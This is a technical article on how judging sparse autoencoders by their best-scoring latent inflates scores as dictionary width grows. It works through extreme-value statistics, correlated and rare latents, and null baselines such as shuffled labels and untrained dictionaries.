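# Comparing sparse autoencoders of different widths when each is judged by its best latent

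## Sparse autoencoders and the best-latent score

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers train SAEs on language models, image models and game-playing models in the hope that single directions will correspond to things a person can name, such as French text or a black disc on a certain square of a board. The training doesn't use labels for these things, so researchers who want the direction for French text have to search for it afterwards among thousands or millions of candidates. They usually score every candidate against labelled examples and keep the best.

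Researchers often use that best score to grade the whole dictionary. But the largest of many noisy scores tends to grow with the number of scores, even when none of them measures anything real, and the dictionaries being compared can differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more. A bigger dictionary can therefore look better by luck. How much better depends on which quantity the researcher maximises and over what set.

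### Encoder, decoder and width

At a given layer, a language model holds a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, $d$ is 2,304. An SAE with $N$ latents turns $x$ into $N$ numbers and then back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

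$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses this form as its baseline. The first line is the encoder. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each entry $z_j$ of the result is the activation of latent $j$. The second line is the decoder, in which column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $j$ contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. A latent is thus a learned unit with an activation on every input and a fixed direction in activation space. The number of latents, $N$, is the width of the dictionary.

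Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activation, so that most entries of $z$ are zero. The average number of nonzero entries per input is called L0. Some designs set L0 directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations and zeroes the rest. One of the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 has 131,072 latents and $k = 32$, so about one latent in 4,000 is active on a given token.

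The width is usually much larger than $d$. The standard reason is superposition, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that models encode more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other. Nobody knows how many such features a model has. Gao and colleagues argue that a dictionary must be very large to recover them all, since language models learn many concepts, and they went from about 2,000 latents up to 16 million. Reconstruction error fell steadily as the width grew, and bigger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. But reconstruction error can't be used to decide when to stop adding latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no structure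 worth studying.

Researchers tend to train SAEs of several widths on the same activations and compare them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs from Google DeepMind for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the widths run from about 16,000 to a million latents. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on that same layer, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) adds another series that reaches 524,288. The widths available for this one layer therefore differ by a factor of about 250. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), smaller dictionaries tend to hold coarse latents that many inputs share, while larger ones have room for more specific concepts.

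Width also includes dead latents, which never activate. Gao and colleagues report that 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead, and they cite an earlier Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

### The latent score and its maximum

A concept, for present purposes, is a property for which inputs carry labels, such as "this text is in French". A latent score $s_j$ is a number that states how well latent $j$ tracks the concept. It may be a correlation, or the loss of a small classifier that sees only $z_j$, or an F1 score. F1 treats the latent as a yes-or-no detector and combines precision (how many of the texts it fires on are French) with recall (how many of the French texts it fires on):

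$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of French texts on which the latent is active, $FP$ is the number of non-French texts on which it is active, and $FN$ is the number of French texts on which it is inactive.

The table below is a constructed example with invented data: 1,000 texts, of which 200 are French, and a dictionary of five latents.

| Latent $j$ | Active on French texts | Active on other texts | $s_j$ (F1) |
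|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 160 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.04 |

The best-latent score is the largest entry in the last column:

$$M = \max_{1 \le j \le N} s_j = 0.80$$

Latent 2 has the highest F1 score. Latent 4 is active on every text, so it carries no information about language, yet it scores 0.33. Latent 1 fires on a fifth of the French texts and a fifth of the others, so it carries no information about language either, but it scores 0.20. An F1 score well above zero is therefore not enough to show that a latent is linked to language. Latent 3 fires only on French texts but misses most of them, perhaps because it responds only to French recipes.

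To judge whether a score is evidence of a link, we start with a null hypothesis, which states that the link does not exist, for instance that the activity of latent 2 is unrelated to whether a text is French. A p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If someone had chosen latent 2 before seeing any scores, the p-value would be the probability of latent 2 alone scoring that high. But latent 2 was chosen because it had the highest score, so the p-value for $M$ has to be the probability of the largest of all $N$ scores being that high.

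### Metrics that take a maximum

Published evaluations of SAEs take this maximum often, though seldom under that name. Gao and colleagues collected 61 binary classification tasks, among them sentiment in product reviews, the language of a text and the occupation of a person. For each task they fitted a one-variable logistic classifier to every latent and recorded the best loss:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) - (1-y)\log\big(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\big]$$

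The label $y$ is 0 or 1, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability. Lower loss is better, so the minimum over $i$ is a best-latent score with the sign reversed, and the metric is its average over tasks. The formula contains a single expectation, so the same inputs are used to fit $w$ and $b$, select the latent and compute its score. The paper describes no held-out data for these probes. Setting $w = 0$ is always allowed, so no latent can do worse on those inputs than a constant guess at the base rate, and an irrelevant latent will nearly always do slightly better. The weight can also be negative, so a latent whose value drops on French text can be the best one for detecting French. Even dead latents can be selected, because $z_i$ is the value before the activation function sets it to zero. Gao and colleagues call the metric "quite noisy" and suggest more and better tasks as a remedy.

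For image models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match latents to attributes that people have marked in pictures. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero. If $y_a$ is the list of yes-or-no annotations for attribute $a$, and $z^{l}_{\mathrm{bin}}$ the list of yes-or-no activations of latent $l$, the match is

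$$l_a^{*} = \arg\max_{l} F_1\big(y_a,\, z^{l}_{\mathrm{bin}}\big)$$

and the dictionary's score is the average, over attributes, of the F1 that each winner achieved. As defined, the same annotations enter the choice and the score. Klotz and colleagues are unusual in stating outright that a larger pool of candidates inflates the result.

Board games offer concepts with exact labels. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained only on sequences of moves in the game Othello, and Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, evaluate dictionaries of its activations by a metric called coverage. There are 192 board properties, one for each of 64 squares and three states (mine, blank, theirs). Each latent becomes a yes-or-no detector $\phi_{i,\tau}$ that fires when the activation exceeds a fraction $\tau$ of the latent's own maximum. Then

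$$\mathrm{coverage} = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{1}{192} \sum_{g} \max_{i} F_1\big(\phi_{i,\tau};\, g\big)$$

with $g$ running over the properties and $\tau$ over 0, 0.1, and so on up to 1. The scores come from 1,000 held-out games, but "held-out" has a limited meaning here: the paper describes no further split between games that choose the latent and threshold and games that score them. The evaluation masks the 64 blank properties while still dividing by 192, which caps coverage at 0.667.

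In Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, the maximum has a different job. The benchmark tests how well various methods find the representation of a concept such as animals or countries, and the SAE method begins by ranking latents. Its latent score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{p_{zy} - p_z\, p_y}{\sqrt{p_z(1-p_z)\; p_y(1-p_y)}}$$

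Here $p_z$ is the share of inputs on which the latent is active, $p_y$ the share that belong to the concept, and $p_{zy}$ the share for which both hold. The coefficient is zero when the two overlap exactly as often as unrelated variables would. The researchers threshold each latent at nine levels, keep its best coefficient, and select the 16 latents with the highest results. The final grade depends on steering rather than on the coefficient. The researchers push the language model's activations along the chosen latents' directions and have another model judge the resulting text, using test prompts separate from those used for tuning. A latent selected by luck therefore gets no advantage from that luck in the final grade. However, the benchmark tries 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 latents and reports whichever number scored best for each concept, so the reported score is still a maximum over five options.

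Other evaluations select the latent by a simpler rule and then train a probe on it. Karvonen and colleagues rank latents by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) uses the same ranking but computes the difference on training prompts only.

### Maxima inside maxima

In several of these metrics $s_j$ is already the winner of a smaller contest. If each latent gets $T$ thresholds, the full search is

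$$M = \max_{j}\, \max_{t}\, s_{j,t}$$

which runs over $N \times T$ scores. The Gemma dictionaries in Appapogu and colleagues have about 65,000 latents, so nine thresholds make some 590,000 correlations per concept. Neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same detector, and nine of them therefore add much less opportunity for luck than nine times as many latents would. They still add some, and the width alone understates the search.

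Coverage also depends on whether the threshold is shared across properties or chosen separately for each. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) introduced coverage with a single threshold $\tau$, chosen to maximize the average over all properties; the best value was typically 0, 0.1 or 0.2. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) also calls its metric coverage, but chooses both the latent and the threshold separately for each property. This version never gives a lower score, because an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. Suppose there are two properties and two thresholds, and the best latent for one property scores 0.9 at the low threshold and 0.5 at the high one, while the other property has the reverse. Coverage is then 0.7 with a shared threshold and 0.9 with separate thresholds, for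 the same dictionary on the same data. Separate thresholds also leave far more room for chance to raise the score, because each property is scored by the best of all $N \times T$ detectors, whereas a shared threshold is chosen by its average over many properties.

A search can also involve repeated passes through a dictionary or a choice among checkpoints. Klotz and colleagues' second matching method builds a small group of latents for each attribute, searching the whole dictionary at each step for the latent that best fits what remains unexplained. Cao and colleagues picked the best configuration of each of eight SAE designs from a large grid, with coverage as one of four criteria, but they used the winners only to set a common L0 of about 219. They then took the checkpoint closest to that sparsity from each design, whatever its score. If they had reported the winners' coverage instead,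 the search would have included every checkpoint in the grid.

### Three questions behind one number

Researchers might use a best-latent score of 0.80 to answer any of three questions, each of which requires different evidence: whether this dictionary has a latent for the concept, which latent that is, and whether a wider dictionary represents the concept better.

$M$ is most naturally suited to testing whether the dictionary contains such a latent. The null hypothesis is that no latent in the dictionary is related to the concept, and any latent can refute it. Cao and colleagues describe coverage as a check on whether the dictionary contains a latent that tracks a property. All eight of their dictionaries have 8,192 latents, so width cannot bias the comparison among them.

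Anyone who intends to monitor or steer a model through its best latent needs to know which latent that is. If, in another constructed case, the table above had a sixth latent with a score of 0.79, the evidence that something in the dictionary tracks French would be as strong as before. But it would be hard to tell which latent was best, and a fresh sample of texts could easily reverse the order. Often the best latent is clearer than that. *A is for Absorption* (2024) searched for the latents that best detect a word's first letter, using two selection rules. One compares each latent's encoder direction with that of a trained classifier, and the other takes the latent with the largest positive weight in a sparse probe. The results were nearly identical, since in most cases one latent stood out. This agreement is reassuring for first letters, which leave a strong trace in the activations. It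 would be less reassuring for a weak concept, because two rules that use the same labels can both select a latent that fits those labels by chance.

Comparing widths is the hardest of the three, and $M$ fits it worst. The null hypothesis here is that both dictionaries serve the concept equally well. Even if each contains a genuine French latent, the wider one can score higher because it had more candidates. Yet evaluations often use their scores to compare widths. Gao and colleagues conclude that their quality metrics, including the single-latent probes, generally improve with the number of latents. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on contrasting texts, reports a consistent rise in predicted interpretability across 15 SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. These trends may well be real, but training often changes along with width. According to *Inference and learning in sparse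 autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 were trained on 4 billion tokens at the smallest width and 16 billion at the largest. A gap between two best-latent scores can thus combine the effects of a better latent, a longer search and a different training run, and the scores alone do not show how much each contributes.

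## Why the best score rises with width and with noise

Of the three contributions, the longer search is the one that probability theory can size, at least when the scores are simple. Suppose that none of a dictionary's $N$ latents has anything to do with the concept. Their scores then differ only because of which texts happened to end up in the labelled sample. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one such null score is at most $x$. The best-latent score $M$ is at most $x$ exactly when every score is, and for independent scores with the same distribution the probabilities multiply:

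$$P(M \le x) = F(x)^N$$

This formula is exact for every $N$, and *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) starts its account of independent variables from it. If a single null latent reaches a given score once in a thousand samples, the best of five null latents reaches it with probability $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.005, and the best of 4,096 reaches it with probability 0.98.

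### Gaussian noise

To get from $F^N$ to a typical value of the maximum we need to know $F$. Many scores are averages over texts, or close to it, so a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ is the natural first choice. The probability that such a score exceeds $t\sigma$, for large $t$, is roughly

$$\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{t\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

On average, $N$ times this many scores lie above $t\sigma$. The maximum tends to fall near the point where that expected count equals one, since a much higher threshold usually has no score above it and a much lower one has several. Setting the count to one and taking logarithms gives

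$$\frac{t^2}{2} + \ln t + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi = \ln N$$

For large $N$ the first term on the left dominates, so $t \approx \sqrt{2 \ln N}$ and the expected best score is near $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. At realistic widths this is too high by about a tenth. The two smaller terms supply the correction. Putting $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ in place of $t$ inside the logarithm and solving again gives

$$b_N = \sqrt{2\ln N} - \frac{\ln\ln N + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}}$$

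Some accounts, including that of Majumdar and colleagues, keep $\ln\ln N$ and drop the constant $\ln 4\pi$. The resulting error vanishes as $N$ grows, but at 65,536 latents the two terms are nearly equal (2.41 and 2.53), and dropping the constant overstates the maximum by more than a quarter of $\sigma$.

The maximum still varies from sample to sample around $b_N\sigma$. With $a_N = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, its distribution approaches the Gumbel distribution:

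$$P\big(a_N(M/\sigma - b_N) \le x\big) \to e^{-e^{-x}}$$

*Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) uses these same constants. A Gumbel variable has mean $\gamma \approx 0.577$ and standard deviation 1.28, so the best score has an expected value of about $\sigma(b_N + \gamma/a_N)$ and a standard deviation of about $1.28\,\sigma/a_N$. At 65,536 latents this standard deviation is $0.27\sigma$, so the best null score varies much less than any single null score. Practically every search will produce a high maximum by chance, and repeating the search on new texts will produce another of about the same size, usually from a different latent.

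*Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks* (2019) gives the joint limit of the top few values. This limit implies that the gap between the best and second-best null scores is usually small, averaging $\sigma/a_N$, or $0.21\sigma$ at 65,536 latents.

The distribution of the maximum converges slowly to the Gumbel form. The leading term of the largest error, which Lei and colleagues put at $(\ln\ln N)^2/(16e\ln N)$, falls by less than a tenth between 4,096 and a million latents. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, reduce the error with better constants. They centre the maximum on the value that a single score exceeds with probability exactly $1/N$ and rescale it slightly, which for $N = 1{,}000$ cuts the largest error from about 0.053 to 0.015. Calculating the expected maximum doesn't require the limit, because a computer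 can integrate $F^N$ directly. The table gives the expected maximum of $N$ independent Gaussian scores, in units of $\sigma$.

| Width $N$ | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ | $b_N + \gamma/a_N$ | Direct integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4.08 | 3.65 | 3.63 |
| 16,384 | 4.41 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
| 65,536 | 4.71 | 4.31 | 4.29 |
| 1,048,576 | 5.27 | 4.89 | 4.87 |

### Correlations on n labelled texts

If a latent and a concept are unrelated, their sample correlation has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled texts. This is 0.1 for 100 texts and 0.05 for 400. Multiplying the last column above by $\sigma$ gives the chance floor, which is the best-latent score to expect when no latent is related to the concept.

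A correlation can't exceed 1, so its upper tail is thinner than a Gaussian's. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) states that the squared correlation between independent Gaussian variables exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1/2$ and $(n-2)/2$. The third column below uses this distribution instead of the Gaussian.

| Width $N$ | $n = 100$, Gaussian | $n = 100$, exact law | $n = 400$, Gaussian | $n = 10{,}000$, Gaussian |
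|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| 16,384 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 65,536 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.043 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.049 |

The formula $b_N + \gamma/a_N$ rounds to 0.37 in the first cell. With 400 texts, the exact distribution and the Gaussian approximation agree to two decimal places.

The floor rises slowly with width and in direct proportion to the noise. Widening the dictionary 256-fold, from 4,096 latents to a million, raises it by 34%. Cutting the labelled set from 100 texts to 56 would do the same. Using a quarter as many texts doubles the floor. Doubling it through width alone, starting from 4,096 latents, would take about three trillion latents. A researcher worried about this effect should therefore look at the size of the labelled set before the size of the dictionary. With 100 texts, chance alone produces a gap of more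 than 0.1 between the best scores of the narrowest and widest dictionaries in the table. With 10,000 texts the gap is 0.013, too small to matter for most comparisons.

If a strongly negative correlation also counts as a match, as it does in the probes of Gao and colleagues, each latent can match in two ways, so searching $N$ latents is about the same as searching $2N$ for positive correlations alone. At 65,536 latents, this raises the floor from $4.29\sigma$ to $4.44\sigma$.

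Chance correlations can be much higher when the search is for a group of latents instead of a single one. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, studied the best correlation that any linear combination of $s$ predictors, chosen from a pool of $N$, reaches with an unrelated target across $n$ samples. For independent predictors, $n$ times the square of that correlation behaves like the sum of the $s$ largest out of $N$ squared standard Gaussians. With 65,536 latents and 1,000 texts, the best single latent reaches about 0.14 by chance and the best three together about 0.23. In one of their examples, they predicted the activity of one gene in 90 people from 25 measurements that an algorithm had picked out of 47,292, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. They call the fit remarkable but ask whether it is any better than a spurious one, which nobody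 can judge from the correlation alone.

### One real latent among the null ones

So far no latent has had any link to the concept. Now let one of them have one, and write each score as a true value plus noise:

$$s_j = \theta_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the correlation that latent $j$ would have on unlimited data. It is zero for every latent except one, which we call the real latent. The table below is a constructed example with $n = 100$ and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on every score. The real latent has a true correlation of 0.3 in one case and 0.6 in the other.

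| Width $N$ | True value 0.3: mean best score | Real latent wins | True value 0.6: mean best score | Real latent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.38 | 28% | 0.60 | 99% |
| 65,536 | 0.43 | 11% | 0.60 | 95% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.49 | 3% | 0.61 | 86% |

A true correlation of 0.3 lies below the chance floor at all three widths, so the best score is little more than the floor, and the latent that achieves it is usually a null one. Someone comparing these dictionaries would see the best score improve from 0.38 to 0.49, although the real latent is equally good in each of them and has become almost impossible to find. Even when the real latent scores best, chance has raised its score, because the floor is well above its true correlation.

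When the true correlation is 0.6, the bias almost vanishes because null latents seldom score higher than the real one, and noise lowers the real latent's score as often as it raises it. The table overstates the remaining bias, since the noise in a sample correlation shrinks as the true correlation grows. That noise is about $(1-\theta^2)/\sqrt{n}$, which for $\theta = 0.6$ is 0.064 instead of 0.1.

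The size of the bias therefore depends not only on the width and the sample size but also on the strength of the real latent, which is what the researcher wanted to find out. Subtracting the floor from every best score would be wrong, since at 65,536 latents it would turn an accurate 0.60 into 0.17. An average over many concepts also mixes strong ones, for which width adds almost nothing by chance, with weak ones, for which most of the apparent gain may be chance.

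### Scores that are not Gaussian

The $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ rule depends on how quickly the Gaussian tail thins out. For other tails the maximum grows at other rates, but if its distribution converges after shifting and rescaling, the limit always has one of three shapes.

| Limit | Upper tail of one null score | Growth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | thins out faster than any power of $x$ | $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for a Gaussian tail, $\ln N$ for an exponential one |
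| Fréchet | power law, $P(s > x) \sim x^{-\alpha}$ | $N^{1/\alpha}$ |
| Reversed Weibull | ends at a maximum value and approaches it as a power law | creeps towards the maximum value |

The maximum grows much more when the tail is heavier. From 4,096 latents to a million, it grows by a factor of 1.34 with Gaussian tails, about 1.67 with exponential tails and 4 with a power law of exponent $\alpha = 4$. A tail can be quite heavy and still belong to the Gumbel type. *Extreme fluctuations in noisy task-completion landscapes on scale-free networks* lists the lognormal under Gumbel, with the normal, exponential and gamma distributions, and the Pareto under Fréchet.

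The maximum of standardised averages over many texts is of the Gumbel type if the averaged quantity has light tails. In that case, according to *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*, the tails of the averages are almost Gaussian. A raw difference in mean activation, such as Karvonen and colleagues use to rank latents, is more sensitive to extreme values. If activations have power-law tails, a single extreme text can determine a latent's score, and the maximum is of the Fréchet type. The maximum of t-statistics computed from a handful of texts is also of the Fréchet type, because a t-distribution has power-law tails.

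Correlations cannot exceed 1. For a fixed number of texts, the exact distribution for Gaussian latents falls off as a power law near 1, so strictly correlations fall under the reversed Weibull. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* notes that the best null correlation can get close to 1 as the number of candidates grows without limit. But with 100 texts, once the best correlation is near 1, halving the remaining distance takes $2^{49}$ times as many latents, so no real dictionary comes near this regime. In practice, it matters whether the number of texts, $n$, is large enough for the Gaussian approximation to hold far out in the tail. Fan and colleagues cite a result that $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of latents, must be small compared with the cube root of $n$. At 65,536 latents, $(\ln N)^3$ is about 1,400, which suggests that the approximation needs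 thousands of texts rather than a hundred.

F1 scores also cannot exceed 1. When they are computed from yes-or-no activations on a finite set of texts, they can take only a finite number of values, and a null latent has a tiny chance of matching the labels perfectly. With enough latents, the maximum would be 1, and no smooth limit applies.

### Latents that rarely fire

The tables above use the same distribution for every null latent. Real latents differ in how often they fire, which changes the tails of their distributions even when the standard deviation stays the same. In a constructed example, ten of 100 texts are French and each latent is either on or off. When the labels are assigned at random, the correlation of any such latent with French has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{99}$, or about 0.10, whether the latent fires on one text or on fifty. But the chance of a high score depends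 on how many texts the latent fires on.

| Texts on which the latent fires | Highest possible correlation | Chance of 0.42 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.0091 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0007 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Gaussian approximation | none | 0.000015 |

A latent that fires on two texts can score high with only two coincidences, and they occur together about 600 times as often as the Gaussian approximation predicts. The latent in the first row fires on only one text. It scores 0.30 if that text happens to be French, which has a probability of one in ten, and slightly below zero otherwise, so most of its variance comes from a rare jump. A latent that fires on fifty texts gets its variance from many small coincidences that mostly cancel.

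In a mixed dictionary, the rare latents therefore tend to produce the best score. If the dictionary holds 1,000 independent null latents that each fire on three of the 100 texts, there is a 52% chance that at least one fires only on French texts and so scores 0.53. The Gaussian formula for 1,000 latents predicts a best score of about 0.32. Graded activations don't remove the problem, because a latent with one enormous activation and many small ones behaves much like a latent that fires once. Fan and colleagues warn that the largest spurious correlation is sensitive to heavy-tailed data in this way.

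F1 is less vulnerable because it also counts the texts that a latent misses. A latent that fires on two of the ten French texts and nowhere else has perfect precision but an F1 of only 0.33. Under F1, a latent that wins by luck is more likely to be one that fires about as often as the concept occurs.

Widening a dictionary at constant L0 also makes its latents rarer, because the average latent fires on a share $L0/N$ of inputs. When the score is a correlation, the chance floor can then rise faster than $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Klotz and colleagues kept 32 latents active per image while they varied the width from 128 to 4,096, so the average latent's firing rate fell from 25% of images to 0.8%. They also scored SAEs with random, untrained weights at each width, and the best-latent F1 rose steadily with width for both of their image collections and both of their image models. The larger pool of candidates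 is surely part of the reason, but the rise does not isolate the $F^N$ effect, because the firing rates changed at the same time and random directions still respond to what is in an image.

### Correlated latents and dead latents

The $F^N$ formula multiplies probabilities, so it is valid only if the scores are independent. Latents in one dictionary often fire on the same texts, for instance when training has split one concept among several latents. If the labels are random, the correlation between two latents' scores equals the correlation between their activations, so when one of two latents that fire together scores high by chance, the other tends to as well.

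For Gaussian scores there is a ceiling that holds whatever the dependence. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. For any positive $\delta$,

$$e^{\delta\, E[M]} \le E\big[e^{\delta M}\big] \le \sum_{j=1}^{N} E\big[e^{\delta s_j}\big] \le N e^{\delta^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because $e^{\delta M}$ is one of the terms in the sum, and the third holds because each score is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation at most $\sigma$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\delta$ gives $E[M] \le \ln N/\delta + \delta\sigma^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $\delta = \sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, which gives $E[M] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This bound doesn't require the scores to be independent.

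When scores are positively correlated, the formula for independent scores gives an upper bound on the chance floor, which is useful for long searches over near-copies. If each of 65,536 latents has nine thresholds, treating the 589,824 scores as independent gives a floor of $4.76\sigma$, compared with $4.29\sigma$ for one score per latent. The true floor lies between the two, probably nearer the lower figure. The bound assumes Gaussian tails, so rare latents can push the maximum above it, as the three-text latents did.

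A common way to express dependence is the effective number of latents. This is the number of independent scores whose maximum would behave like the maximum of the actual scores. Majumdar and colleagues derive it for a sequence of $N$ variables whose correlations die out over a distance $\xi$. They cut the sequence into blocks of length $\xi$, take the largest value in each block, and treat the $N/\xi$ block maxima as independent. Latents have no natural order, but clusters of similar latents can serve as the blocks. If 65,536 latents were 16,384 distinct ones in four copies each, the effective number would be 16,384 and the floor would drop from $4.29\sigma$ to $3.97\sigma$. This drop is small because the floor depends on the logarithm of the effective number.

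An influence shared by all latents has a much larger effect. Suppose that every latent is more active on long texts, and that this gives each pair of scores a correlation of 0.5. If the French texts in the sample happen to be long, all the scores go up together. The expected maximum of 65,536 such scores is $\sqrt{0.5} \times 4.29\sigma$, or $3.03\sigma$, the same as for about 500 independent scores. But a single effective number is misleading here, because the shared influence makes the maximum vary far more than it would for 500 independent scores. If a threshold is set so that the maximum of 500 independent null scores exceeds it 5% of the time, the maximum of the correlated scores exceeds it about 18% of the time.

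*Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* describes a way to test whether an effective number $n_E$ exists when testing many correlated genetic markers. If it does, the smallest p-value across all tests must follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and $n_E$. Researchers can therefore fit a Beta distribution with both parameters free and check whether the first is close to 1.

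The effect of dependence among latents also varies with how many latents remain independent. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 predictors, of which 500 had pairwise correlations of 0.8, and found that the largest spurious correlation was close to the value for 1,000 independent predictors. The difference is small because the 500 predictors outside the correlated block have an expected maximum of $3.04\sigma$ on their own, against $3.24\sigma$ for 1,000 independent ones.

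Geneticists have two main ways to estimate an effective number of tests, and both need care with SAEs. One uses permutations, which preserve the dependence between tests. A later section applies them directly to latents. *Cell Specific eQTL Analysis without Sorting Cells* ran 13,124 correlated tests on permuted data, found an average smallest p-value of $8.15 \times 10^{-5}$, and divided 0.5 by it to get 6,134 effective tests. The factor of 0.5 is questionable, because the smallest of $N$ independent p-values has a mean of $1/(N+1)$. Using that mean would give about 12,270 effective tests, nearly as many as were run. The choice hardly matters for a chance floor, since halving the number lowers the expected maximum by less than $0.2\sigma$.

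The other way starts from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix of correlations between tests. One formula in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \sum_i f(|\lambda_i|), \qquad f(x) = \mathbf{1}[x \ge 1] + x - \lfloor x \rfloor$$

Independent tests have eigenvalues of 1 and contribute one each, while a block of identical tests has a single large eigenvalue and contributes one in total. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that this formula and a close relative agreed well with simulations. But SAE latents usually far outnumber labelled texts. A correlation matrix computed from 100 texts has at most 99 nonzero eigenvalues, each of which contributes less than 2, so the formula gives less than 198 even for 65,536 truly independent latents. That would put the chance floor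 near 0.27, whereas the exact law gives 0.41. Computing the correlations on a far larger set of unlabelled texts fixes this, since correlations between latents don't require labels.

Dead latents cannot raise the maximum, because they have an F1 of zero and no defined correlation. The same is true of a live latent that is silent on every labelled text, so the formulas should use the number of latents that vary on the labelled texts. (The probes of Gao and colleagues are an exception, since they can select dead latents too.) The correction is usually small. In the Anthropic dictionary with 12 million live latents out of 34 million, counting only the live ones lowers the Gaussian floor by about $0.2\sigma$. Apart from this chance effect, dead latents can also lower a score by leaving fewer latents to represent real concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains SAEs on synthetic data whose true features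 are known. One design in that test had the best F1 and correlation scores overall, but its scores dropped when L0 was low, apparently because many of its latents had died. All the dictionaries in the test had 4,096 latents, so dictionaries of equal width can still differ in how many candidate latents they have.

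## Measuring what chance alone produces

Formulas for the chance floor need inputs that researchers seldom know well, such as how heavy the tails of the score distribution are and how strongly the latents depend on each other. Measuring the floor takes fewer assumptions. Researchers remove the link they want to test, repeat the whole search, and record the best latent's score. This comparison is called a null. Different nulls remove different links, so the choice of null determines what a high score is evidence of.

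### What each null keeps and destroys

The table lists the main nulls for SAEs. If a null scores about as high as the real dictionary, that counts against the claim in the last column.

| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | All activations and the number of positive labels | The link between labels and inputs | Some latent in this dictionary tracks the concept |
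| Untrained dictionary of equal width | The network, the labels, the width and form of the SAE | Everything the SAE learned | Training the SAE gave it a better latent for the concept |
| SAE with a frozen random encoder | Training of the decoder and thresholds | Learned patterns of when each latent fires | The score depends on learned firing patterns |
| SAE with a frozen random decoder | Training of the encoder | Learned directions | The score depends on learned directions |
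| SAE trained on a randomly initialised network | SAE training, the texts, the network's architecture | What the network learned | The network learned to represent the concept |
| Random latents with the same firing rate | The trained dictionary and how often a latent is active | The choice of latents for the concept | The chosen latents affect the model more than equally active ones do |

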